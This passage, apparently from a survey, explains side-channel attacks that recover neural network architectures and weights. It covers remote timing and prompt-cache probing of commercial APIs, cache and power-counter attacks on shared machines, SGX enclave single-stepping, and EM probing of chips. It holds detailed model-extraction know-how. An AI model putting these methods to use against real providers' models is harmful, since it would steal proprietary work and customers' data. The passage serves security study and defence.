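Methods that use only text measure something closer to the total parameter count. Li's test of obscure facts places several commercial models, including GPT-5 Pro and Grok-4, between 0.6 and 2.2 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction band of about a factor of 3.2. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, instead derives a lower bound on the parameter count from how well a model predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The bound held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts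 models tested.

### When the hardware is unknown

Ellis and colleagues correct for an unknown GPU by timing other models on the same service. They fit the slope of response time against ℓ² × d, ignoring depth, first on their own hardware and then on the service. The ratio of the two slopes estimates how much slower or faster the service is. In a test across two types of Nvidia GPU, the H200 and the A100, errors were about 50%, similar to those on a single type.

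The correction assumes that the two sets of models are about equally deep. Deeper models also raise the slope, so the ratio mixes depth with hardware speed. If the service's models had 64 layers on average and the attacker's reference models had 32, the calculated depth of the hidden model would be half its true value. If the service offered only the hidden model, the calculation would always return the average depth of the reference models. The attacker can avoid this error by timing a model of known depth on the service, but not if the company sells only secret models.

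The same GPU may perform differently at two companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that latency and throughput varied widely among companies hosting the same open models, even when prices were similar. Serving software adds more variation. Sun and Xiao describe how mainstream programs work in steps, each with a token limit. In vLLM, a popular open-source program, the default limit is between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, depending on memory. A 16,000-token prompt may therefore take eight steps and share each one with other customers' requests. Ellis and colleagues, by contrast, timed one request at a time on servers they controlled.

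### Timing that the server reports itself

Some services make timing attacks easier by reporting their own processing times. Gu and colleagues could read server-side times in more than half of the APIs they tested, often from undocumented fields in the response headers. These times exclude network delay and jitter.

Several companies document such fields. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists a header with the time spent processing each request, and Fireworks AI's *Performance Metrics Overview* describes one with the server's time to first token. Groq, a company that hosts open models, reports separate times for queueing, reading the prompt and writing the answer. In a sample response from its documentation, the request queued for 37.5 milliseconds, and the model then read the 18-token prompt in 0.7 milliseconds. A customer timing that request from outside could not have separated the two times.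 vLLM can also report queueing time separately from the time to first token, according to its *Per-Request Metrics*, but only if the operator turns the feature on.

NightVision needs output data even when timing is precise. Groq's API does not return log probabilities, so the width phase would fail there, and an attacker could learn only the product of depth and width.

### Prompt caching and OpenAI's embedding model

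NightVision's timing prompts repeat a fixed passage, which would distort its measurements on the many commercial services that use prompt caching. These services store the keys and values from one prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same text. The later request then skips much of the prefill, so its timing would no longer be a reliable measure of the model's depth. Starting each prompt with different random text would avoid this.

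The same time saving can reveal that a model is a decoder-only transformer. In a decoder-only transformer, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values for the start of a prompt stay the same when the ending changes. In an encoder, every token attends to all the others, so a different ending changes the computation for the whole text. A service can therefore reuse a shared opening before different endings only if the model is decoder-only. Almost all chat models are decoder-only, but embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search, can be either type, and OpenAI had not disclosed which type its own were.

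Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers from California in September and October 2024, using prompts of 5,000 random letters, each counted as one token. They produced cache hits by sending a prompt between one and 25 times, then timing a request that shared its first 95%. They produced misses by timing a fresh random prompt. They collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They required a significance level of 10⁻⁸, with stricter thresholds where they ran several tests. With 250 timings of each kind, the 10⁻⁸ level requires the two distributions to differ by about 27 percentage points at some response time.

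Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they found no significant difference in response times after one or five priming requests, but 25 gave a *p*-value of 2.6 × 10⁻¹² on the client's clock and 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the server's. They think OpenAI was spreading requests over several servers with separate caches. In one series of 25 identical requests, six took between 32 and 39 milliseconds and the rest took at least 76.

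A service could also answer quickly by returning a stored embedding of a similar text. Gu and colleagues ruled this out by checking that changing the text's ending changed the embedding. They conclude that the model is a decoder-only transformer, assuming that it is a transformer. The assumption matters because a recurrent network also reads text in one direction and could reuse its computation for a shared opening.

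The test is informative only when it finds caching. It found none for the embedding models of Google, Cohere and Mistral, which could mean that the models are encoders or that the companies did not cache prompts. It can also miss caching that exists. DeepSeek's API reported how many tokens came from its cache, but Gu and colleagues found no difference in the response times.

The time saved by a cache hit may be an unreliable clue to the model's size. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the gap between hit and miss times was bigger for larger models, but much smaller on a newer H100 GPU than on an A100. Gu and colleagues tested Llama models of every available size on Fireworks and found hits about equally easy to detect at all sizes. A provider may run larger models on more or faster GPUs, which would hide the difference.

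The audit's conclusion is much narrower than NightVision's estimates but more certain. Gu and colleagues only needed to detect a difference between two kinds of request to the same model on the same service, so they didn't need to know the hardware or profile any other model. NightVision relies on the absolute response time, so anything that changes β changes its estimates. The audit also examined a product on sale, whereas Ellis and colleagues checked their method on open models with published architectures.

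### What providers changed

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, at least 60 days before publication. Their main concern was privacy, because seven providers shared a cache among all customers, so a fast response could reveal that another customer had recently sent the same text. At least five providers made changes, such as ending this sharing or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the problem in its embedding API.

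These changes protect other customers' prompts but not the architecture, because an attacker can prime and test the cache from the same account. Gu and colleagues also detected the shared-opening effect in OpenAI's embedding model from a single account.

Later tests suggest that separate caches have become normal. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that connected directly. Fahey did find sharing between customers who connected through OpenRouter, an intermediary that sends many customers' requests under its own account. Sun and Xiao write that commercial APIs now limit caches to an organisation, workspace or account, and that Fireworks and vLLM give timing attacks as the reason. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, its own API has also separated the caches of workspaces within an organisation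 since February 2026.

Customers can now also detect cache hits without timing. Anthropic's API reports how many tokens it read from the cache. In Fahey's test of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from a single account, the response times of hits and misses did not differ significantly, but the API's token counts revealed the hits. If a provider reported such counts for a secret embedding model, a customer could learn from them that the model reuses computation for inputs with the same opening.

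## What can an attacker on the same machine recover?

A remote client gets one measurement from each query, the total time until the answer arrives. An attacker running a program on the victim's machine can repeatedly time small events, such as the program's own memory accesses, while the neural network runs. These timings reveal a sequence of events, such as the start of each matrix multiplication, whose order and number reflect the neural network's layers. Network jitter does not affect the timings because they are measured on the machine itself.

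### How a shared cache leaks

A processor takes much longer to read from main memory than to do arithmetic, so it keeps copies of recently used data and program code in smaller, faster memories called caches. Data and code move in fixed-size pieces called lines, usually of 64 bytes. The desktop chip that Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas attacked in the work described below has four cores, each with its own small caches, and an 8-megabyte last-level cache that all four share. A program on one core can therefore affect, and detect, what a program on another core has stored in the shared cache.

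The most precise technique, Flush+Reload, works when attacker and victim use the same copy of a software library, and operating systems often keep only one copy in memory for all programs. The attacker chooses a line of the library's code, removes it from the cache with a special instruction, waits a moment, and then times a read of the same line. The read is fast if the victim has run that code since the removal, which brings the line back into the cache, and slow if not.

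Prime+Probe needs no shared library. Each line of memory can be stored in only a few places in the cache, called a set. The attacker fills one set with its own data, waits, then times how long the data takes to read again. If the victim has used a line that belongs in the same set, that line has pushed out some of the attacker's data, so the read is slow. The signal is noisier than with Flush+Reload, but in the final version of *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) consider Prime+Probe more practical because most cloud providers have turned off the memory sharing that Flush+Reload needs.

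In both versions of their attack, Yan and colleagues repeated the check every 2,000 processor cycles, or about 0.7 µs at 3 GHz. One of their published traces covers part of a single matrix multiplication and has about 13,000 checks.

### Cache Telepathy: counting blocks of a matrix

Yan and colleagues first described the attack in 2018. It works because software usually computes convolutional and fully connected layers with a matrix multiplication routine called GEMM (generalised matrix multiply), and a layer's design determines the sizes of its matrices.

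For a convolutional layer, the software writes the numbers of each filter in one row, which gives a matrix with one row per filter. It then writes each patch of the input that a filter covers in one column of a second matrix, and multiplies the two. Layer 4 of the nine-layer classifier that Duddu and colleagues attacked has 32 input channels, 64 filters of size 3 × 3 and a 16 × 16 output map, so its matrices have these sizes:

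| Matrix | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | 64 (one per filter) | 288 (32 channels × 3 × 3) |
| Input patches | 288 | 256 (16 × 16 positions) |
| Output | 64 | 256 |

An attacker can infer the network's architecture from these sizes. The filter matrix has 64 rows, so the layer has 64 filters. Its 288 columns divided by the previous layer's 32 output channels is 9, so the kernel size is 3. If the next layer's input has a quarter as many positions as this layer's output, a step in between has halved the height and width. The attacker can also work out the number of convolutional and fully connected layers by counting multiplications, after accounting for the software repeating a convolutional layer's multiplication for every input in a batch.

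Cache attacks remove the ambiguity between width and depth that limits remote timing attacks. One wide layer and four narrower ones can take the same total time, but a cache attacker sees one large multiplication for the wide layer and four smaller ones for the narrower layers.

The attacker learns the matrix sizes by counting blocks. A large matrix does not fit in the cache, so fast libraries cut it into blocks that do. On the machine that Yan and colleagues used, the popular open-source library OpenBLAS cut one dimension into blocks of 512 and another into blocks of 256. Before multiplying, it copies each block into a compact buffer, using a separate function for each of the two input matrices. The attacker watches one line of code in each function to count how often the victim calls it.

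The number of blocks gives a rough size for the dimension, and the duration of the last blocks refines it. OpenBLAS splits what remains at the end into two equal blocks. Suppose the block size is 512 and the attacker counts four blocks, the last of which takes three quarters as long as a full one. The dimension is then about 2 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 1,792. The filter count is easier to determine, because the library copies the filters in groups of only 24. In the published trace, the victim called the second copying function 11 times, which means there were between 241 and 264 filters. Yan and colleagues assume that designers use multiples of 64, which leaves only 256.

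The extra connections in ResNets also leave traces. The software has to add two layers' outputs where they meet, so the pause before the next multiplication is unusually long. The attacker then looks for an earlier layer whose output is the right size to be the other half of the sum.

If a dimension is no more than twice the block size, Cache Telepathy gives the attacker only a range. The attacker can often narrow the range by ruling out impossible values, such as a kernel size that isn't a whole number. Cache Telepathy also cannot distinguish a pooling layer from a convolutional layer that moves its filters two positions at a time, because both halve the feature map's height and width.

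### How far did the candidates shrink?

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared the number of designs an attacker would have to consider with and without the attack. For a convolutional layer, they allowed 32 filter counts and 11 kernel sizes, or 352 combinations. VGG-16 has five distinct kinds of convolutional layer, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², possible designs without the attack. The table also includes results for Intel's Math Kernel Library (MKL), which is closed-source.

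| Condition | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | more than 5.4 × 10¹² | more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either technique | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The starting numbers of possible designs depend heavily on the counting method. The 2018 version of the paper gave more than 10³⁵ designs for VGG-16 because it counted all 16 layers instead of the five distinct ones. Both versions ended with 16 candidates. The starting numbers also assume that the attacker knows the number and types of layers, so they understate what the attack contributes.

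The search allows only filter counts that are multiples of 64, so it would have missed the nine-layer classifier of Duddu and colleagues, which has layers with 32 filters. An attacker could allow more filter counts, but more candidates would then remain.

The attacker next trains each remaining candidate to see which performs best, so the cost depends on how many remain. Assuming two GPU days per network and $3 an hour, Yan and colleagues estimate about $2,000 for the 16 VGG-16 candidates, $74,000 for the 512 ResNet-50 candidates and $884,000 for the 6,144 that remain with MKL. The worst case in the table leaves 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates, far too many to train, because MKL handles small matrices with a different routine that skips the copying functions, and Prime+Probe was too noisy to follow that routine.

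Yan and colleagues ran the victim and attacker as ordinary programs under one operating system, on separate cores of the same chip, with the neural network limited to a single thread. The attacker needs no special privileges but must share the last-level cache with the victim, know which matrix library the victim uses, and have analysed that library's code. Flush+Reload also requires the two programs to share the library's memory. Yan and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to run code on the victim's machine because some cloud platforms let customers upload their own code, so an attacker could pose as another customer.

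### DeepRecon: watching which functions run

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler attack called DeepRecon. It monitors the functions that TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks, calls to start each operation, rather than the arithmetic itself. TensorFlow has separate functions for convolution, max pooling, ReLU and so on, and calls the relevant one once per layer. By using Flush+Reload on one cache line in each function, an attacker can see which functions the victim calls and in what order.

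The attacker needed only one run of the victim's network and did not have to send any queries. For ResNet-50, the attacker counted an average of 54.7 convolutional layers, when the true number was 53, and 15.9 merges (the points where a skipped connection rejoins), when the true number was 16. Across eight kinds of operation, the errors added up to about three or fewer, out of 62 operations for VGG-19 and 173 for ResNet-50. Hong and colleagues found no pattern in the errors, which they attribute to other programs disturbing the cache and to the victim calling a function just as the attacker was reading the cache line.

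DeepRecon can detect that a layer is convolutional, but not how many filters it has or how large they are. Hong and colleagues therefore filled in these details from knowledge of standard designs. ResNets consist of two kinds of block, one with four convolutional layers and one with three, so the sequence of operations shows which block comes where, and the whole pattern matches ResNet-50. This method can identify a known design, but for a new one it recovers only the sequence of operations without their sizes.

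Hong and colleagues also trained decision trees to identify 13 public networks from their operation counts, with 50 observations of each network. The best tree identified every test example correctly, and the trees averaged 90.5% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing.

The attacker needs an ordinary user account or a program on the victim's machine, such as a malicious browser extension, and must share the victim's copy of TensorFlow in memory. The attacker must also know the library and its version to find the lines to watch. Hong and colleagues argue that the attack should still work when a GPU does the arithmetic, since the functions that launch each operation run on the CPU, but they report tests on only one machine, which had a laptop processor.

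### What followed the first cache attacks

Both attacks are now mostly of historical interest, although later work builds on them. *GANRED* (Liu and Srivastava, 2020) aimed to find the exact design instead of a list of candidates. The attacker runs candidate layers and compares the cache trace of each with the victim's trace. Once a candidate matches the first layer, the attacker keeps it and moves on to the second. Because the attacker does not try combinations of layers, the work grows in proportion to the number of layers. But *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack fails if the victim uses a setting that is not on the attacker's fixed list for each layer.

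Park and colleagues also explain why the older attacks have become harder to apply. Attacks such as Cache Telepathy depend on how a particular library divides its matrices, so they lose accuracy when the software changes. Newer processors also make the attacks harder. On the chip that Yan and colleagues used, removing a line from the shared last-level cache also removed it from the other cores' private caches, so the victim had to go back to the shared cache, where an attacker could observe its accesses. Recent Intel server processors have a "non-inclusive" last-level cache, where removing a line does not have this effect, so an attacker on another core finds it harder to expose the victim's accesses.

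### DeepTheft: reading the processor's own power meter

Intel and AMD processors have counters that track energy use so that software can manage it. Intel calls this feature RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). A program that reads the counters repeatedly gets a rough power curve without any measuring equipment, unlike an attacker who holds a probe to the chip. *DeepTheft* reconstructs a network from this curve.

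The main difficulty is the low sampling rate. The counters give about 1,000 readings a second, while a comparable attack with a physical probe took at least 47,000. A fully connected layer may last only one or two readings, so the boundaries between layers, which are easy to see at the higher rate, are not visible in the curve.

The attacker first profiles a machine of the same model as the victim's. On such a machine, the researchers recorded 50,000 energy traces from 10,000 networks and labelled each reading with the layer running at the time. They then trained a neural network to assign those labels. It combines a design from image processing, which detects shapes in the energy curve, with one that tracks the order of events. Standard training penalises every mislabelled reading equally, so the network would learn to ignore layers with only one or two readings. The researchers therefore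 added a second penalty that counts each layer once, however long it lasts.

The attacker uses the labels to split the victim's trace into layers, then uses seven more networks to estimate each layer's settings. Five of the settings, such as kernel size, have only a few common values, so the attacker can choose from a short list. The number of filters in a convolutional layer and the number of outputs in a fully connected layer can take many values, so the attacker estimates how much computation the layer did and solves for the missing number. For example, if a layer with a 16 × 16 output map, 32 input channels and 3 × 3 filters did about 4.7 million multiplications, it must have 4,718,592 / (16 × 16 × 3 × 3 × 32) = 64 filters.

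The attack was tested on 5,760 traces from 1,152 networks that were not in the training set, including ResNets with up to 152 layers. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy, measured by the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the sequence, and the layers' settings with an average F1 score of 99.60%. It needed only one trace per network. On the same low-rate data, the learning method from the earlier attack with a probe scored 41 percentage points lower on the sequence of layers.

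These scores apply to a limited range of designs. The networks came from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families or were randomly generated, with kernel sizes of 1, 3, 5 or 7 and filter counts that are powers of two. The test networks were built from the same parts as the training networks, but they were new to the attacker, so the attack extracted their architectures rather than just identifying known ones.

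This is a local attack in the sense used here because the attacker must run code on the victim's physical machine, although surveys disagree on whether to call attacks that read power through software remote. On a normal Linux system, ordinary users lost access to RAPL after researchers showed that it could leak secrets. The attacker in *DeepTheft* instead ran code in a Docker container, where the counters were still readable in version 20.10.18. *DeepTheft* also read them from a rented virtual machine on one type of Amazon server. The researchers reported the problem to Docker in July 2023, and its security team acknowledged it and prepared a fix. Results were similar when the researchers replaced the energy readings with the processor's changing clock frequency, which any user of an ordinary Ubuntu server could read.

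The attacker needs no shared library and does not analyse the library's code. But a layer's power use depends on the software running it, so an attacker who profiled with the wrong library would probably do much worse.

### Single-stepping a protected enclave

Some processors offer stronger protection by running a program in memory that even the operating system cannot read. Intel calls its version SGX and the protected memory an enclave. A model's owner could run it in an enclave on a rented server to keep it secret from the company that owns the server. Enclaves do not share memory with other programs, so Flush+Reload does not work against them. Park and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the operating system can still recover the model's architecture.

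The operating system cannot look inside the enclave, but it decides when the enclave runs. With SGX-Step, a research tool, the attacker sets the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave after about one instruction, records how long that step took, and lets the enclave resume until the next interruption. Repeating this gives the latencies of millions of instructions. The operating system also manages the enclave's memory pages, so the attacker can see which page each step accessed, but not what the page contains.

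An attacker can learn very little from one latency, because most instructions take only a few cycles and the interruption adds noise. Sometimes a step covers two instructions, or none. Park and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging ten runs of each profiled network and 50 of each victim. They used the page numbers to line up the runs and discarded stretches where the number of steps differed.

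They then recovered the network in two stages. In the first, a neural network reads the latencies in segments of about 500 instructions and labels each segment with the library function it probably belongs to. Merging the repeats leaves a list of functions in the order they ran. Different types of layer call different functions, so the list reveals the layers, as well as settings that determine which functions run, such as the activation function.

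The second stage recovers the sequence of basic blocks that ran inside each function. A basic block is a short run of instructions that always executes from start to end. Park and colleagues used a statistical model of how one block can follow another to find the sequence that best fits the latencies. A loop repeats the same blocks, so the number of repeats gives the setting. In Darknet, a neural-network library written in C, one function adds a constant to every output of a fully connected layer. If the block inside its loop runs three times, the layer has three outputs.

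Park and colleagues trained the attack on 300 randomly generated image classifiers and tested it on 100 others, for each of three libraries. They recovered the number of layers every time. The table gives the accuracy for some of the other details.

| | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the architecture recovered | 97.3% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Lowest share for any network | 75.0% | 68.2% | 65.5% |
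| Number of filters | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Kernel size | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Outputs of fully connected layers | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Size of max-pooling blocks | 71% | 58% | 72% |

The attack was weakest at recovering the size of max-pooling blocks, because only one Darknet function depends on it. By contrast, several functions repeat their loops in proportion to the number of filters, so an error in measuring one of them need not matter.

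The averages slightly overstate the attack's success, since it can score over 90% on a network and still get a filter count wrong. The test networks also followed the same 24 layouts as the training networks. LeNet and VGG-7, two well-known networks with other layouts, are a harder test. The attack identified every layer type in LeNet but got the settings of one convolutional and one pooling layer wrong. In VGG-7, it got only one activation function wrong.

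Even an imperfect reconstruction was useful for further attacks. Park and colleagues used it to make adversarial images, and 57.8% fooled LeNet, compared with 34.0% of images made using the best standard network they tried. For VGG-7, the figures were 83.4% and 46.0%.

Encrypting the enclave's memory hides the weights and the data, but not the number of steps the program takes or the time each step takes. The network's architecture determines both, because a layer with more filters makes the program repeat its loops more times. The attack works even if the multiplications do not depend on any secret value, so following the usual rule for secure cryptographic code, that secret data must not affect which instructions run, would also require hiding the architecture's loops.

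This attack requires more privilege than any other in this section. The attacker needs full control of the operating system, which a dishonest cloud provider already has and others could get by breaking into a device. The attacker must also know the library and its exact version, have a copy of the program that runs in the enclave, and be able to run the victim's model repeatedly. Some of the library analysis is manual, and the attacker has to repeat it, usually with less effort, when the version changes. Park and colleagues tested the attack on a desktop computer with one core reserved for the enclave and frequency changes turned off, conditions that an attacker who controls the machine can set up. They expect their method to work on AMD's and Arm's protected environments and on Intel's newer one, TDX, because other researchers have single-stepped programs in all three, but they tested it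 only on SGX.

### Shared graphics processors

Most large models run on GPUs, where there is less evidence that a local attacker can extract the architecture. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack that works when attacker and victim take turns on one GPU. The attacker runs several small programs alongside the victim's network, which slows the network down and gives the attacker more measurements of each layer. Nvidia's profiling tool, CUPTI, records the delays as the GPU switches between programs, and a neural network trained on known models infers the sequence of layers from them.

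The attack, which appears to be *Leaky DNN* (2020), rebuilt two image classifiers, ZFNet and VGG-16, with high precision, according to the survey. Both are simple stacks of layers. The attacker does not need access to the victim's model or code, but must be able to run programs on the same GPU and use the profiling tool.

A newer attack works even when the attacker and victim use different GPUs. Servers for large models connect several GPUs with fast links, which Nvidia calls NVLink. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found that a program on one GPU can detect the traffic of a program on another. Some of Nvidia's counters add up the data from every program that uses a link, and ordinary users could read them. Where the counters are not readable, the attacker can send data over the link continuously and time the transfers, which slow down when the victim is also sending.

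Using the counters, Zhang and colleagues identified which of 18 applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. The list mixed deep-learning models with scientific programs, so the attack identified whole applications rather than recovering a network's architecture. They also detected traffic between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud, where customers are supposed to be isolated from each other. There the attacker could not slow the victim's traffic and so depended on the counters. In this cloud setting, they identified which 3D character a victim was drawing, with an F1 score above 88%, but did not try to identify neural networks. Nvidia has released a driver update that can block access to the counters, but the major cloud providers let customers install older drivers that lack the restriction.

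The experiments covered GPUs with the first two generations of NVLink. The third generation and the switches that connect larger groups of GPUs were left to later work. The attacker needs a program running on a GPU that shares a link with the victim's, and recordings of the applications on the list, but no administrator rights or other knowledge of the victim's library.

Other shared connections in a server leak information in a similar way. An attacker can send traffic over the links to storage, network cards or GPUs and look for delays caused by the victim. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in GPU memory, states that such attacks can recover "coarse properties like model size or architecture", but not the weights.

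## What can an attacker with physical access recover?

An attacker who can get close to the hardware doesn't need to run software on it. A probe near the chip or its power cable records a continuous signal while the network runs, so the attacker can measure each layer separately, whereas a remote customer can time only the whole answer. With enough recordings, the signal can also reveal the network's weights.

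These attacks mostly threaten models inside devices that leave their owner's control, such as cameras, drones and cars. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, gives the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. The survey also includes cloud providers as possible attackers, because they house the hardware.

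### Why chips leak

A chip's transistors draw a little current each time they switch. The total current changes as the chip computes, which produces a changing magnetic field around the chip and its cables. An attacker can therefore record either the power consumption or the electromagnetic (EM) emission. Researchers call the recording of one run a trace.

The kind of operation has a large effect on the trace. A convolution keeps many circuits busy and a pooling layer only a few, so the signal rises and falls as the network moves from layer to layer. An attacker can often see this in a single trace, and most attacks on architecture rely on it. Attacks on weights rely on the much smaller effect of the numbers in the calculation, which is normally lost in the noise unless the attacker combines thousands or millions of traces. Kocher and two colleagues introduced both single-trace and multi-trace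 analysis in 1999 to extract keys from cryptographic devices.

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, used the second kind on small processors called microcontrollers. In these chips, the wires that carry data return to zero before each instruction, so loading a number takes power roughly in proportion to how many of its binary digits are 1. Suppose a secret weight is either 3 or 5. An input of 3 gives a product of 9 (1001 in binary, with two ones) or 15 (1111, with four). An input of 5 gives 15 or 25 (11001, with three). The signal should therefore be stronger for the input 5 if the weight is 3, and for the input 3 if the weight is 5.

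The attacker sends many random inputs and predicts the number of ones for every possible weight. The weight whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is probably the right one. This works only if the attacker knows the numbers that the weight multiplies. In a deeper layer, those numbers are the outputs of the previous layer, so the attacker has to recover the weights layer by layer, starting with the first.

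### A whole network from a microcontroller

Batina and colleagues attacked an 8-bit microcontroller and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, a type of chip common in wearables and household devices. They opened the chip's package, held an electromagnetic (EM) probe above the chip and fed the network random inputs. They assumed the attacker did not know the network's architecture.

A microcontroller does one multiplication at a time. Each neuron's multiplications end with an activation function, such as ReLU, which looks different from a multiplication in the trace, so the researchers could count neurons by eye. In a network with hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, for example, one stretch of the trace shows 20 multiplications followed by a ReLU, repeated 50 times. This matches the last hidden layer, where each of the 50 neurons takes 20 inputs from the previous layer.

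Timing revealed which activation function the network used. The researchers measured each function 2,000 times on the 8-bit chip, with these results in microseconds:

| Activation function | Shortest | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 222 | 189 |
| Tanh | 52 | 211 | 185 |
| Softmax | 724 | 877 | 814 |

Sigmoid and tanh take almost the same time on average, but the shortest tanh took a third as long as the shortest sigmoid, and the two respond differently to positive and negative inputs. The times on the Cortex-M3 were different, so an attacker has to profile each type of chip. A remote attacker could not make these measurements, because the researchers read the start and end of each function from the EM trace.

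Layer boundaries were harder to find, because neurons in adjacent layers look much alike. The researchers found them while recovering the weights. A neuron in the same layer as the previous one multiplies the same inputs, while a neuron that starts a new layer multiplies the outputs of the layer before it. The attacker tries to recover the neuron's weights under both assumptions, and the correct one gives the stronger correlation. This also reveals the network's depth, which Duddu and colleagues inferred from running time.

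The recovered weights were slightly off. In one case, the attack returned 0.890625 instead of 0.89. Errors of this size made almost no difference to the three networks rebuilt from the Cortex-M3.

| Target | Original accuracy | Accuracy of the recovered network |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, for analysing side-channel data | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons, for handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
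| Three convolutional, three pooling and one fully connected layer, for CIFAR-10 | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The digit network has about 279,000 weights, based on its layer sizes. The attack on the CIFAR-10 network required up to 50,000 traces. The substitutes that Duddu and colleagues trained lost far more accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 attack recovered less of the architecture than the table suggests. It did not try to recover the kernel size or the number of positions a filter moves at each step, so the attacker would have to know or guess them (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, 2025, *AI Attacks AI*). Joud, Moëllic and colleagues later developed a way to recover precise weights from a faster microcontroller, the Cortex-M7, but they list the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its sum, as a critical unsolved problem (2022, *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network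 Parameters*).

### Reading the architecture from larger chips

A GPU runs too many threads at once for anyone to count neurons by eye, but its power use drops sharply between steps of a network. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recorded these drops with a $3 magnetic sensor placed within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable, without having to open anything.

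The sensor took 47,000 readings a second. A neural network labelled each reading with the operation that was probably running, and other networks estimated each layer's settings from the strength and length of its part of the signal. These estimates can contradict each other. For example, the attacker might estimate 60 output channels for one layer and 66 input channels for the next, but these numbers must match. A solver finds the smallest changes to the estimates that make all the layers fit together. Given only these two numbers, it would choose 63 for both.

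Maia and colleagues profiled 500 networks and tested the attack on 64 others, some with more than 500 steps. The attack recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of the 64. On average, correcting a recovered sequence took about 12 changes per 100 steps. Estimates of the convolutional layers' settings were 96–97% accurate. Short, rare operations were harder to recognise, with F1 scores of 0.50 for average pooling and 0.59 for sigmoid, compared with 0.99 for convolution. The sensor could not reveal weights because the signal depended on the kind of operation, not on the values being computed.

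*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) addresses the easier problem of identifying a known model. The attacker has one EM trace from a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for running models in devices, and knows that it is running one of 15 public image classifiers. The traces show differences that a remote attacker would miss by measuring only running time. NASNetMobile took about as long to run as EfficientNetB4, but its signal often fell almost to zero, which made it easy to recognise. MobileNetV2 and the small version of MobileNetV3 also had similar running times. The three DenseNets had very similar patterns but clearly different running times. The pattern mostly identified the model's family, and the running time identified the specific model within it.

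The conditions favoured the attacker because the researchers profiled and attacked the same physical device, slowed its GPU to 76 MHz (a twelfth of its top speed), and had the board signal when each inference was about to start.

### Commercial accelerators

Many devices run neural networks on accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips that do little else. Gupta and colleagues attacked NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia has published and uses in some of its Jetson computers. They ran the smallest version of NVDLA on a programmable chip and recorded the chip's power consumption while Linux ran in the background.

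The duration of a convolution revealed the kernel size. The researchers found the number of filters by counting bursts in the trace, because this version runs at most eight filters at once. A layer with 20 filters runs in groups of eight, eight and four, which appear as three bursts. Three bursts mean the layer has between 17 and 24 filters. The signal is stronger when more filters run together, so the height of the last burst narrows the number to 20.

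The attack recovered the settings of LeNet, a small classifier, with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers had profiled 42 variants of a four-layer network and considered only kernel sizes of 3, 5 and 7. They did not try to recover weights. They also summarise a 2025 attack by Kurian and colleagues on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator chip. That attack recovered architectures, including those with connections that skip layers, but took about three hours per layer. At that rate, a 50-layer network would take just over six days.

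### Taps on the memory and PCIe buses

An attacker with physical access can also tap the connections between chips. In a computer with a separate GPU, the processor sends work to the GPU over a link called PCIe, and the GPU exchanges data with its memory chips over a memory bus. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who can see the memory addresses on these connections but not the data, so encrypting the data would not stop the attack.

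The GPU splits a network into many small programs, and one convolutional layer can use more than ten. The PCIe traffic shows when each program starts and ends. The memory traffic shows how much data each program reads and writes, and which earlier program wrote the data it reads. This reveals how the layers connect, including connections that skip layers.

Programs from different layers can look alike, and Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30% of them when they considered each one separately. They did better with a method from speech recognition, which uses the rest of a sentence to work out an unclear word. Their system learned from thousands of randomly generated networks which layers usually follow each other. Correcting its output took two changes per 100 layers for VGG-16, four for ResNet-34 and 13 for a large NASNet.

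The layer sizes were less certain, and several designs remained possible for ResNet-18. Even so, adversarial images made with the recovered designs caused the target to give a particular wrong answer 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for images made on other ResNets and at most 25.5% for images made on other network families.

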